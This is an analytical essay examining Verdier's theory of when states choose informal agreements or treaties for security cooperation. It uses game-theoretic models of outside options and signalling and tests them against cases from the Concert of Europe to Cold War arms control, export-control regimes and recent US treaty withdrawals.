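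In *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy (2022) conclude from their earlier models that an imperfect fallback can be attractive enough to rule out every unwritten contract, and that the parties may gain by destroying the fallback. In their first model, the fallback was a court-enforceable contract, and the closest equivalent for states is a treaty. Two governments would have less to fear from breaking an informal understanding if they could easily replace it with a tolerable treaty. Verdier's model excludes this possibility because states choose the form of their agreement at the start and never change it.

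### Does it help to have more partners?

Verdier writes that after the Soviet bloc collapsed, "outside options multiplied and informalism thrived". His own calculations do not support a link between multiplying options and informalism. His model predicts more informal agreements when all states go from no alternative to one, but no further increase when they all go from one to five.

The number of possible partners makes no difference because a state can find an acceptable one in every round without losing anything. If partners suit only some purposes, having more of them raises the chance that at least one will do. For example, if each has a 30 percent chance of being suitable, a state with three possible partners has a usable outside option 66 percent of the time, and a state with five has one 83 percent of the time. This would make Verdier's historical claim more plausible, but the extra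 choice would help cheats as well as honest states. Informal agreements become more likely only if honest states gain more from it than cheats do.

Unequal outside options can also undermine cooperation. In the worked example, every respondent cooperated when only the initiator could leave, but that result depended on an equal division of the turns. Verdier points out that an initiator with a much better outside option would want all the turns for itself. With f = 4, it would get 4 in every round, or 40 over the game, compared with 25 from an equal division. A respondent with b = 1 would lose 1 in every round, so it would refuse. Only harmony types would accept, and the initiator would exploit them. Verdier suggests that search costs or a less one-sided way of bargaining would prevent this outcome. More power for one side therefore does not always lead to more informal cooperation, because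 past some point the strong state asks for too much.

### When nobody knows the other side's options

In practice, cooperation can worsen states' outside options, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. A country that closes its own arms factories and relies on an ally's weapons will find it harder to leave the alliance. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, studies cooperation when each government knows how dependent it would become but not how dependent its partner would be.

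In his model, two states can choose shallow cooperation, which is easy to reverse, or deep cooperation, which brings larger gains but requires changes that are hard to undo. After making these changes, they bargain over the gains. Some states are vulnerable, meaning that deep cooperation would badly damage their outside options.

In an invented example, shallow cooperation is worth 10 in total and gives each state 5, while deep cooperation is worth 16. After deep cooperation, leaving would give −2 to state A, which is not vulnerable, and −22 to state B, which is vulnerable. The bargaining formula (V + a − b) / 2 gives A (16 − 2 + 22) / 2 = 18 and leaves B with −2. B would refuse this deal, but A could pay B 8 in advance. A would then get 10 and B 6, so both would do better than under shallow cooperation.

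This solution works only if A admits that it is not vulnerable, but A gains by lying whether or not B is vulnerable. If B is vulnerable and A claims to be vulnerable too, B has no grounds for demanding compensation, and A gets 18 instead of 10. If B is not vulnerable, A receives a payment of 8 on top of its 8 from an equal division. Since neither government can trust the other's account of its weakness, states with different degrees of vulnerability cannot use talks and compensation to reach deep cooperation, although both could gain from it.

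If talks lead states to reveal their vulnerability truthfully, unequal pairs settle for shallow cooperation. The weaker state may even have to pay the stronger one for telling the truth. Urpelainen sees a parallel in the 1988 free trade agreement between the United States and Canada, in which Canada made most of the concessions although it had more to fear from dependence. Canada's smaller size could explain this equally well. He also cites France and West Germany, which tried and failed to build a fighter aircraft together between 1983 and 1985. The West Germans wanted an equal partnership, but the French worried that the West Germans would learn the technology and then compete for export markets.

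A treaty would not solve the problem by itself, because states in the model can already commit themselves to the terms of the deal. A costly signal would help only if it were less costly for vulnerable states than for others, and Urpelainen doubts that many such signals exist. Delegating the work to an international organization could prevent later bargaining, but most agreements rely on governments to change their own policies. The model therefore bears more on how far states will cooperate than on which legal form they will choose. The model raises a problem for Verdier because his mechanism depends on a believable threat to leave, which deep cooperation can remove. His mechanism is a better fit for agreements that leave both sides about as free as before, such as an exchange of information, than for agreements that require irreversible changes.

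### Do outside options come first?

Even if informal agreements are more common where states have outside options, those options may not be the cause. In a 2010 article on non-binding alliances, Songying Fang and Kristopher Ramsay discussed the reverse possibility, that states have outside options because their agreements are loose. According to Verdier, they argued that the rigid alliances before 1914 made it harder to search for other partners. This weakened the leverage of Russia and Austria-Hungary, the powers that had initiated the two alliances.

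Treaties could encourage more treaties by reducing other states' choice of partners. Among five great powers, a state that is negotiating with one of the others can turn to three more if the talks fail. If two of those three sign an exclusive alliance, only one is left, so the next state to negotiate has more reason to secure a partner by treaty.

Verdier accepts this as a description of the short term but thinks it leaves out why Russia and Austria-Hungary signed formal alliances in the first place. In his view, they signed because they already had no alternatives when they negotiated them. The two accounts are compatible, since a shortage of partners could lead to the first treaties and those treaties could make the shortage worse. But if both are right, a simple correlation between outside options and informality exaggerates the effect Verdier wants to measure.

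A growing threat could also be a common cause, reducing a state's choice of partners and making it want firmer promises from those it has. The state would then sign treaties even if its alternatives had no influence on the form of its agreements. Verdier calls threats and outside options "dual images of each other", because a threat comes from an enemy and an outside option from a possible friend. To separate these explanations, a historian would need to find cases in which a state's alternatives changed for reasons unconnected with the threat or with earlier treaties, and check whether the form of its agreements changed afterwards.

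### Search, reputation and partners without substitutes

The difficulty of finding a new partner discourages cheating, as in the example of the 56 percent limit, but it also makes an honest state slower to leave. In Verdier's worked example, an initiator with b = −1 that stays with a cheat still receives payoffs worth 5. It will leave only if a fresh start, minus the loss from searching, is worth more than 5. If the initiator alone bears this loss, its threat to leave disappears once the loss reaches about 14, which is more than half of the 25 it can expect from a good partner. Informal cooperation therefore works best when the honest side can easily find a new partner and the cheat cannot.

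A bad reputation can produce that difference. The economists' more pessimistic results depend on new partners knowing nothing about a player's past, and even weak information helps. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* lets partners write letters for each other once they have begun to cooperate. Nobody can verify the letters' contents, but their existence still shortens the slow start of new relationships. Ghosh and Ray accept that in small populations cheating can also spread from one relationship to the next until it harms the player who began it, which gives everyone a reason not to cheat first.

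Great powers are few and watch each other closely, so a model of anonymous strangers probably exaggerates how easily a state that cheats could start again with a new partner. But Verdier goes too far the other way in assuming that everyone sees every move. Governments often choose informal agreements for secrecy, and other states cannot punish the breach of a promise they don't know about. If the agreement is vague, a state that cheats can also claim that it misunderstood. The more a government uses informality to hide or blur its commitments, the less it can rely on third parties to enforce them.

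For some problems, a state has no substitute for its partner. If North Korea cheated on an arms control agreement, South Korea could ask the United States for more protection, but no agreement with another country would remove North Korea's weapons. The United States and China would be in the same position if only the two of them could reduce some danger from AI. Verdier's mechanism cannot protect an informal agreement in such cases, so his theory implies that the states need a treaty unless both are harmony types.

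That conclusion depends on another of Verdier's assumptions, that states punish cheating under an informal agreement only by leaving. In the missile example, a state with only one possible partner got 14 by cheating and 30 by cooperating, because its partner could stop cooperating. That calculation does not require a treaty. Verdier relies on treaties to define cheating and its punishment, but a precise informal text could do both. If states respected that text, having no substitute partner could make informal cooperation easier, because a state that cheated could not replace the partner it lost.

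## When does choosing a treaty signal that a state puts little value on its alternatives?

A government may find it hard to tell how tempted its partner is to leave an agreement. Verdier argues that the choice of legal form can reveal this, and that a state may choose a treaty over an informal agreement to show that it does not value its outside option, especially when that option is to act alone.

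Choosing a treaty can send this signal when other governments fear that the state will act alone or leave whenever it likes, and when a treaty is a greater burden on a state that means to do so than on one that does not. If the state accepts a treaty anyway, the others can infer that it puts little value on its freedom to leave.

Inferring from a state's choice of a treaty that it puts little value on its alternatives goes beyond Verdier's model. There, a state must give something up to enter a treaty, which screens out states that would cheat, and a state that refuses the treaty gets nothing. In the earlier worked example, a cooperative respondent expects 20 − 5b from the treaty and gives up 13.79 to enter. With b = 0, it keeps 6.21, so if we add an outside option, it will accept the treaty only if that option is worth less than 6.21. With b = −2, it keeps 16.21 and will accept even if it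 could get 16 elsewhere. Acceptance therefore shows that a state prefers the treaty to its alternatives, but a state that gains a great deal from cooperating may still have very good alternatives. Accepting an informal agreement reveals less, because a state can join without giving anything up and leave when something better comes along.

### Paying in advance and paying later

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by paying in advance, for example to mobilize troops. Or they can tie their hands by ensuring they will suffer later if they break their word, as when voters punish a leader for backing down. A treaty can do both, since negotiation and ratification use up time and political support beforehand, and a state suffers further if it breaches the treaty. Verdier thinks informal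 agreements do little of either.

A hypothetical example shows why the timing matters. Suppose any government gains trust worth 10 as soon as it joins a treaty, loses 4 by ratifying it, and loses 8 if it later leaves. A cooperative government has a 10 percent chance of leaving, and one that prizes acting alone has an 80 percent chance.

| | Cooperative government | Government that prizes acting alone |
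|---|---|---|
| Trust gained | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of ratification | −4 | −4 |
| Expected cost of leaving | −0.1 × 8 = −0.8 | −0.8 × 8 = −6.4 |
| Total | 5.2 | −0.4 |

Only the cooperative government joins. If leaving were free, both governments would gain 6 by joining, and their partners would learn nothing. The cost of ratification alone can separate the two only if they expect different benefits from the treaty, as they do in Verdier's model.

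In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. He left open why this reasoning fails in some real cases. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilizing troops combines both kinds of signal, because a state has to pay for it whatever happens and it also improves the state's chances in a war. Bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects. Treaties also combine the two kinds of signal, but ratifying one does not make a state stronger in the same way, so the result may not apply to treaties.

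Tied hands may also be rarer than Fearon's preference for them suggests. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on military commitments, argues that governments avoid tying their hands for fear of being drawn into the wrong war. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough to let a member stay out of an ally's war without violating the treaty. He expects governments to sink costs instead, which leaves them free to decide later. His argument covers only commitments to go to war. More generally, Martin (2017) argues in *International institutions* that institutions can impose only limited costs on members that break their commitments, but can also make joining costly, so that a state's willingness to join works as a signal.

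Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds of cost. Installment costs fall due over time, like annual dues, and reducible costs are paid in advance but can be partly recovered later. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a promise more believable when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. Neither installment costs nor reducible costs require a treaty. For example, a government that pays every year for joint monitoring under an informal agreement also sends a costly signal.

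### The League of Nations and the United Nations

Verdier reads American support for the League of Nations and the United Nations as a signal that the United States no longer valued isolation as an alternative. Submarine warfare had shown that the country could not protect itself by watching only its own borders. According to Verdier, President Woodrow Wilson's government did not believe limited alliances would prevent war either, so it proposed collective security through a permanent organization.

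The League did not fully reassure France, which wanted a further guarantee, so in June 1919 Wilson signed a separate treaty promising to help France if Germany attacked it. The Senate never voted on that treaty, and it rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the League's Covenant. The Republican leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, would accept the Covenant only with reservations. Under one, the United States would have no duty to defend another member unless Congress agreed in each case. Under another, the United States would be the sole judge of whether it had met its obligations if it decided to leave. Wilson told his supporters to vote against these terms. In March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 for the treaty with reservations, seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

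This history supports one step of Verdier's argument, because the politicians who most valued the freedom to act alone objected to the clauses that would have limited it. But it also shows that a president's signature can mislead other governments. Wilson's choice of a treaty showed what he wanted, but he could not commit his country to it, as became clear during ratification.

The Senate approved the UN Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2. Such a large majority showed other governments that American opinion had changed since 1920. The Charter was weaker evidence of American intentions because it gave the United States a veto in the Security Council, so even a government that meant to keep its freedom of action could join without giving up much. Reiter describes how distrust of collective security after the League's failure shaped the UN, whose main organs received little power of their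 own. The troops and money that the United States sent to Europe over the next few years were better evidence, because it bore the expense whether or not it later kept its promises.

### Germany and China

Verdier's European case is the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, the series of meetings that produced the Helsinki Final Act. Citing a 1999 study by Ingo Peters, he writes that after the Berlin Wall fell, Germany pushed to make the conference a formal organization. Germany wanted to prove that it had not pursued reunification out of narrow self-interest and would keep working with others.

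The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe became the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) at the start of 1995. When the member governments adopted the new name in Budapest, they declared that it changed neither the character of their commitments nor the status of the conference's institutions. Although the OSCE is a formal organization with a secretariat and regular meetings, it still has no founding treaty, so its founding commitments remain informal in the legal sense. Any reassurance that Germany's neighbours took from its support for the OSCE therefore did not come from a legal obligation.

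Germany did make binding promises in the 1990 treaty that settled the terms of unification. It confirmed its borders, renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and agreed to limit its armed forces to 370,000. But the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France still held rights over Germany from the Second World War, and Germany needed their consent. The treaty is therefore evidence of both what those powers required and what Germany wanted to show them.

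Verdier also mentions West Germany's eagerness to join the European Coal and Steel Community, founded by a 1951 treaty. The Western Allies still restricted West German heavy industry then, and joining the Community helped to end those controls. West Germany gave up little freedom it actually had. A state that visibly has no alternatives cannot use a treaty to show that it does not value alternatives, although it may be able to signal how it will behave once it is stronger.

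Verdier's Asian example is China's entry into the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations started in 1994. He cites Alastair Iain Johnston, who argued that China reassured its neighbours by joining and by later accepting a more intrusive agenda and some modest institutions. No treaty created the forum, and Verdier himself calls it informal. If China sent a signal, it did so by exposing its policies to regular questions from its neighbours. The case supports the idea that taking part in an institution can reassure others, but it also suggests that the institution need not be formal.

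The Treaty of Amity and Cooperation in Southeast Asia, which China joined in 2003, is a closer test. Its parties renounce the threat or use of force against each other. China's legislature does not act independently of the Communist Party, so the government could ratify the treaty with little difficulty, and the treaty's procedure for settling disputes applies only if the parties to the dispute agree. In 2016 an international tribunal found, under a different treaty, that China had violated the Philippines' rights in the South China Sea, and China rejected the ruling. China's aims may have changed after 2003, but joining the treaty may also have required too little of China to show what its aims were.

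### Why seek approval for a war?

In Voeten's model, the outside option explains how a superpower can get a resolution past a rival's veto, but not why it would want one. Thompson argues that a powerful state goes to the Security Council because doing so is burdensome. The state gives up some freedom of action, has to bargain with the other members, loses time and exposes its conduct to closer scrutiny. A state with limited aims can accept these burdens more easily than one that wants to dominate a region, so other governments can infer something about a state's aims from its willingness to accept them.

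Foreign voters, who know little about distant conflicts, also learn from the Council's approval. The Council's members have different interests, so their agreement suggests that a war would benefit more than one country. In a January 2003 poll, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. A coalition of like-minded states is less convincing because its members would probably have agreed anyway.

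Thompson tests his theory on the Gulf War of 1990–91. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States could have enforced the trade embargo at once, but it let ships through for weeks while it waited for a UN resolution. It later accepted a deadline of 15 January for Iraq to withdraw, although it had wanted an earlier date and the Soviet Union had asked for the end of the month. American forces then stopped after freeing Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what the UN resolutions allowed, though he also feared the costs of an occupation and the power vacuum that might follow.

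Almost 40 countries sent personnel, and the United States received $54 billion from others. Many might have helped without a Security Council resolution, because Iraq threatened their interests too. Thompson replies that most were deeply torn at first. By November, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European and Arab member of the coalition except Britain had made the Council's approval a condition of supporting an attack. This is good evidence that approval mattered, but some governments may have needed it for legal or domestic reasons and learned nothing new from it about American aims.

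The case also shows that a state can send a signal without making a lasting commitment. Thompson holds that international organizations usually cannot prevent a powerful state from changing course, and he cites the American decision to abandon the UN route before invading Iraq in 2003. The delays the United States had already borne in 1990 gave other governments information about one war, but not about what it would do in the next. The United States also did not have to join a new treaty to send the signal, since it had belonged to the UN for 45 years.

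### What a state loses by breaking a security treaty

If treaties signal restraint, breaking one should alarm other states. Guzman argued that international law has little effect on security because a state that breaks its word mainly loses the chance to make good deals later, which matters less than survival. Blandford (2011) replies in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* that a breach can itself endanger the state that commits it. Rivals may form alliances against it or build more weapons, and other states may refuse it informal help such as bases or overflight rights. A clear rule helps them react together because they can all see when a state has broken it.

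Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914 fits this account. The violation of Belgian neutrality helped persuade the British cabinet to enter the war, which surprised Germany. The 1930s are harder to explain. Between 1933 and 1938 Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles by rearming, sending troops into the Rhineland and annexing Austria, but Britain and France did little. After Hitler broke the Munich Agreement in March 1939, however, Britain promised to defend Poland. Blandford argues that the response differed because many people had come to regard Versailles as unfair and out of date, while Munich was a recent and unambiguous bargain.

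But Hitler's action in 1939 was also more alarming in itself, because he had claimed to want only territory where Germans lived and then occupied the Czech lands. Britain would have had reason to guarantee Poland even without the Munich agreement. The morning after Munich, Hitler had also signed a short declaration with the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, saying that their peoples wished never to go to war with each other again. His later conduct discredited that declaration as thoroughly as the agreement, so we cannot tell from this episode how much the legal form added.

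Signing a treaty is evidence of a state's intentions only if the state could have refused. Germany accepted the Treaty of Versailles under threat of renewed war, so its signature was not evidence that it had given up its ambitions.

### Other reasons to want a treaty

Some governments can ratify treaties much more easily than others. A prime minister with a secure majority may need only a few weeks, while an American president needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The same treaty can therefore be a stronger signal from one party than from another. If an American president offers an informal agreement, partners may wrongly conclude that the United States wants to keep its options open, when the president would have preferred a treaty but could not get 67 votes.

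A state may also want a treaty because it distrusts its partner. Verdier argues that a lack of trust forced the superpowers to support their Cold War arms control commitments with international law. Distrust may also explain why Russia wanted a treaty in 2002, which became the Moscow Treaty. In such cases, the demand for a treaty is better evidence of how a state sees the other side's alternatives than of how it values its own.

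Verdier also concedes that, in theory, states can work together without a treaty, since cooperation can be as informal as acting alone. He argues that choosing to cooperate and choosing a treaty overlap in practice, but his cases do not separate the two. Joining the League meant both giving up isolation and accepting a treaty, so either could have reassured other governments.

Thompson's method may help tell these explanations apart. He asks whether leaders gave the reason his theory predicts, whether the institution constrained them, and whether other governments were worried beforehand and less so afterwards. The table adapts these questions to the choice of a treaty.

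| Why the state wants a treaty | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| To show that it will not act alone | Partners feared this beforehand; the state offered to limit its own freedom; partners became less guarded afterwards |
| To bind a partner it distrusts | The state pressed hardest for limits and inspections on the partner |
| It has no alternative | It looked for other partners without success, or accepted terms that others dictated |
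| Ratification is cheap for it | It signs treaties just as readily when it plainly means to keep its alternatives |

Several of these reasons can apply at once, as they probably did for Germany in 1990. Researchers would learn most from negotiations in which a state could choose between a treaty and an informal text with the same content and the same partners. If the signalling argument is right, the partners should cut back their precautions more after a treaty than after an informal text, for instance by cancelling weapons they had ordered as insurance. None of Verdier's four cases allows that comparison.

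### When leaving becomes common

Recent American withdrawals raise the question of how much choosing a treaty still signals. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization, and both withdrawals took effect a year later. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more organizations and agreements, including the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty that the Senate had approved in 1992. The same order covered the Global Counterterrorism Forum, which has no founding treaty, so the convention's legal form did not protect it from being treated like an informal body.

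Leaving a treaty under its own rules is not a breach, so it may harm a state less than breaking its word. Blandford nonetheless suggests that withdrawing lawfully, or refusing to join, could also make a state look threatening. This effect would be hard to measure for the United States since 2025 because its partners were also reacting to steep new tariffs.

Frequent withdrawals can weaken the signal. If each new exit does less damage to a country's reputation, the penalty for leaving in the earlier example might fall from 8 to 2. A government that places a high value on acting alone then gains 10 − 4 − 1.6 = 4.4 by joining, so both kinds of government join and their partners learn nothing from it. To keep that government out, ratification would have to reduce its payoff by more than 8.4, and the same reduction would leave the cooperative government with less than 1.4.

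Frequent exits may also make partners less willing to trust any government of that country. If joining a treaty brings trust worth only 3, and the original losses of 4 and 0.8 still apply, even the cooperative government's net payoff is 3 − 4 − 0.8 = −1.8. It then has no reason to join, and its partners may mistake its reluctance for a wish to keep its options open.

Changes of government make the problem worse. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Blandford discusses the law professor Rachel Brewster's argument that a new government can repair a state's damaged reputation. By the same reasoning, a new government can make its predecessor's good reputation worthless. Suppose each election has a 50 percent chance of bringing in a president who will leave. Even if partners are certain the current president is sincere, the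 agreement has only a 25 percent chance of surviving two elections. Partners would then have reason to prefer benefits that arrive early, such as money paid in advance or weapons destroyed at the start.

American practice also makes treaties harder to enter than to leave. A president needs the Senate's consent to ratify a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking for it. In December 2023, Congress reduced this imbalance for NATO by barring presidents from leaving the alliance without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. If the law holds, it makes the American commitment to stay in NATO more believable. A president would still have discretion over how to respond to an attack on an ally, because the treaty requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary".

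## Does the history of alliances and security regimes fit the theory?

Verdier illustrates his theory with the history of security cooperation since 1815. He chose security because governments dominate it and his model contains only states. He predicts that informal agreements can no longer hold when outside options disappear. He also predicts that when outside options appear, treaties become more burdensome relative to informal agreements, and governments replace the ones that are too burdensome with informal agreements.

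Nobody has recorded what alternatives each government had in each negotiation, so Verdier uses polarization as a stand-in. Polarization is high when the great powers are in fixed, opposed camps and low when they can still change partners. When the camps are fixed, a state has no other partners to turn to, so he expects treaties in polarized periods and informal agreements at other times.

He applies these predictions only to preventing and managing crises, including through alliances, arms control, military intervention and export controls. He leaves out peace settlements, which states have always made by treaty, as at Vienna in 1815, Paris in 1856 and Versailles in 1919. In his view, conflicts over territory are too sharp for informal agreements because one state's gain is another's loss. This is consistent with his model, in which informal agreements restrain only states that lose little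 by cooperating. But peace settlements often contain the arrangements for managing the next crisis, so it can be hard to decide which agreements to leave out.

### The Concert of Europe

After Napoleon's defeat, Britain, Austria, Prussia, Russia and France managed Europe's crises by calling conferences. This arrangement, the Concert of Europe, had no secretariat or founding charter, and the great powers were not yet in fixed camps. Verdier treats it as a clear example of informal cooperation among states with outside options.

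The Concert nevertheless grew out of treaties. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia promised to fight on against Napoleon and to defend the peace afterwards for twenty years. They renewed their alliance in November 1815, and Article VI of the new treaty provided for regular meetings to discuss their common interests. France joined the meetings in 1818, but the other four powers secretly renewed their alliance against France at the same time.

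The conferences also produced treaties. The powers met in London in 1830 to deal with Belgium's revolt against Dutch rule, and in 1839 they guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in a treaty that Germany broke in 1914.

The alliance of 1815 provided for the meetings Verdier counts as informal, so he would have trouble setting it aside as part of the peace settlement. But the powers soon stopped meeting regularly and called conferences only when a crisis required one. The Concert therefore supports a weaker claim, that great powers with several possible partners handled day-to-day diplomacy informally and used treaties for their most important promises.

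### The alliances before 1914

The rise of Germany gradually divided the powers. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, signed treaties that lasted only a few years, including a three-year treaty with Russia in 1887. Verdier sees these as a way to keep outside options open. If so, a state with outside options can preserve its freedom through a short treaty as well as through an informal agreement.

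Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance in 1882, and France and Russia completed an alliance in 1894. Britain reached agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Verdier counts all of these as formal texts that set out precisely what each state would do in a war. That is true of the Franco-Russian alliance, which specified how many troops each side would send against Germany, but not of the British agreements, in which Britain did not promise military help to either country. The agreement with France settled colonial disputes, chiefly over Egypt and Morocco, and the one with Russia dealt with Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet.

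Britain's military cooperation with France was informal. In 1906, British and French officers began planning how to send a British army to France, and most of the British cabinet did not learn of the talks until 1911. In November 1912, the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, and the French ambassador, Paul Cambon, exchanged letters stating that the planning obliged neither government to fight. The governments agreed only to consult each other if war threatened. In July 1914, according to Benson's *Constructing International Security*, Grey refused to promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral or to give France and Russia a guarantee.

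Verdier's first prediction fails for one of the five great powers when polarization was near its peak. Britain may still have had an outside option, because it had the strongest navy and could stay out of a war on the continent. In that case the theory would fit, but polarization would be a poor measure of outside options, since by that measure Britain had none. Domestic politics may also explain Britain's choice, because many in the governing Liberal Party would have opposed an alliance.

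Verdier also argues that the alliances of this period were not meant to commit their members, who would have fought together anyway because they had no alternatives. In his view, the treaties mainly let military staffs plan together. Yet British and French officers planned together for eight years without an alliance. Italy had a treaty with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral in 1914, arguing that they were not fighting a defensive war, and joined their enemies in 1915.

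### Why write an alliance down?

The political scientist James Morrow asked why states sign alliances when they could wait for a war and then help whomever they liked. According to adambrown.info's summary, *Morrow the strategic setting of choices*, he argued that a written alliance signals that a state intends to help its ally and commits it to doing so. Allies give up some freedom and have to reconcile conflicting interests, so a state that does not intend to fight is less likely to sign. A state that signs and then abandons its ally damages its credibility in later disputes.

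This reasoning suggests the opposite of Verdier's first prediction. If a state plainly has no alternative to defending its partner, everyone already expects it to fight and a treaty adds little. A written promise is most useful when the state could stay out and others doubt what it will do. In 1949, for example, West European governments wanted a treaty with the United States because it had withdrawn from European affairs after the First World War and could do so again. On Morrow's account, we should therefore expect alliances where a state has a tempting outside option but is willing to give it up.

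The two accounts are compatible if the state demanding the treaty and the state giving the promise have different alternatives. Western Europe had no alternative partner in 1949, while the United States did. Polarization cannot capture this difference because it has the same value for every state.

### The Cold War

The Cold War appears to fit Verdier's theory well. By the mid-1950s about 50 countries had signed long-term defence treaties with the United States or the Soviet Union, and the superpowers later put their main arms control commitments into treaties. Even India, a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement, signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971, when the United States was supporting Pakistan.

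But some states could still change sides. Egypt signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union in 1971, expelled most Soviet military advisers a year later, ended the treaty in 1976 and became an American partner. The break between China and the Soviet Union also gave the United States and China a reason to work together. They set out their new relationship in a 1972 communiqué rather than a treaty. This supports the link between outside options and informality, although the two governments' disagreement over Taiwan would have made a treaty very hard to write.

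The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the most important exception. Its 35 participants included both superpowers and almost every European state, in a period when the theory predicts treaties. The participants declared it "not eligible for registration" with the UN as a treaty. Besides accepting Europe's borders, they promised 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The notice was meant to reduce the fear of surprise attack, so it fits Verdier's definition of crisis prevention.

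The Final Act's provisions on borders raise a further problem, because he expects states to settle territory by treaty. West Germany had already accepted its neighbours' borders in treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970, so the Final Act was partly a political confirmation of existing commitments. Western governments also had reasons to avoid a binding text. The United States did not want to recognize the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, and West Germany wanted to keep open the possibility of peaceful reunification. An informal text let both sides accept the status quo without giving up their legal claims, and this did not require any state to have an alternative partner.

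The conference that produced the Final Act became more formal after 1989, as polarization fell, which is the opposite of the second prediction. Verdier explains the change as a German signal of restraint. But if a treaty or formal organization can mean either that a state has no outside options or that it wants to give them up, few cases can count against the theory.

### Export controls

Governments also cooperated informally to keep dangerous technology from spreading. Verdier writes that only one informal export-control group existed during the Cold War, the committee through which Western countries restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. He adds that three similar groups appeared in the Cold War's final years and afterwards. The founding dates and membership figures in the notes to Arms Control Today's late-2003 *Interview With John Bolton* give a different impression.

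| Group | Founded | What it controls | Member states in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear materials and equipment | 40 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological materials and equipment | 33 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and other unmanned delivery systems | 33 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional weapons and goods with military uses | 33 |

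Three of the four multilateral export control regimes began before the Berlin Wall fell. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is particularly hard to explain by polarization, because the United States and the Soviet Union both took part from the beginning. Each needed the other to restrain its nuclear exports, and no other supplier's restraint could substitute, so the threat to find another partner cannot have held the group together.

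Verdier's model allows a different explanation, because harmony types can keep an informal agreement without outside options. The superpowers may have been harmony types here, since each had its own reasons to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. This would explain why the group survived, but it would mean the group was informal because of shared interests rather than outside options.

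Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2007) offers another explanation in *Varieties of Cooperation*. She found that states use networks of officials from different governments where worries about sovereignty or an uncertain future make them reluctant to sign a treaty. The main benefit of a network is flexibility, since leaders are freer to change policy and get around opposition at home and abroad. Treaty organizations serve other purposes, such as making promises more credible. Her argument doesn't depend on the number of available partners, so it can account for informal groups founded both before and after 1989.

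### After the Cold War

Verdier's evidence for the years after 1989 includes the "coalition of the willing" that the United States assembled to invade Iraq in 2003. The United States made separate arrangements with its partners instead of acting through NATO, and it did not expect them all to contribute equally. Richard Haass, then a senior State Department official, described the approach as "à la carte multilateralism".

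Research on ad hoc coalitions has since grown. In 2023, Yf Reykers, John Karlsrud and colleagues defined them as arrangements that states set up at short notice for a particular task and a limited time. Such coalitions existed during the Cold War too. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson began asking other governments to help in Vietnam. South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Thailand and the Philippines eventually sent troops. Britain, France and Pakistan did not, although they belonged to the American-led alliance for Southeast Asia.

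The Iraq coalition also shows that partners can leave without having cheated. Spain withdrew its troops in 2004 after a change of government, and the Philippines withdrew to save a hostage. The American outside option was to continue with fewer partners. Verdier's mechanism would require this option to make partners stay, but it only made the United States less dependent on them.

Most old treaties survived the end of the Cold War, as Verdier accepts. *American Alliances and the Long Peace*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, notes that NATO and other American alliances have lasted for decades, although the average alliance lasts about eleven years. A government may keep a treaty simply because it has already done the work of making it, but that cannot explain why new members joined NATO. In 1994 the alliance offered former communist states a looser programme of cooperation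 without a promise of defence, but Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic pressed for full membership and obtained it in 1999.

Governments also concluded several large new treaties on security and related subjects:

- The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states signed from 1993, bans a whole class of weapons and has its own inspectors.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions, though it has not entered into force.
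- The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel landmines.
- The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court.

Verdier regards the Chemical Weapons Convention as a product of the Cold War because discussions on it began in 1968. The same argument might apply to the test ban, which governments had wanted since the 1950s. It does not apply to the Mine Ban Treaty, because the campaign for that treaty began in the 1990s.

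A better defence of the theory is that the great powers avoided some of these treaties. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty and are not members of the International Criminal Court. States with good alternatives may have been less willing to bind themselves, which would fit the theory. But most other countries chose treaties, and all three powers joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

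Less prominent agreements provide similar evidence. Many governments now sign defence cooperation agreements, which set rules for things like training, joint exercises and arms purchases but do not oblige them to fight for each other. *Defense Cooperation Agreements and the Emergence of a Global Security Network* reports that new alliances are rare, but that by 2010 these agreements linked nearly as many pairs of countries as alliances did. A government can have many of these agreements at once because they are not exclusive. A government with more possible partners may therefore sign more treaties, with fewer obligations in each.

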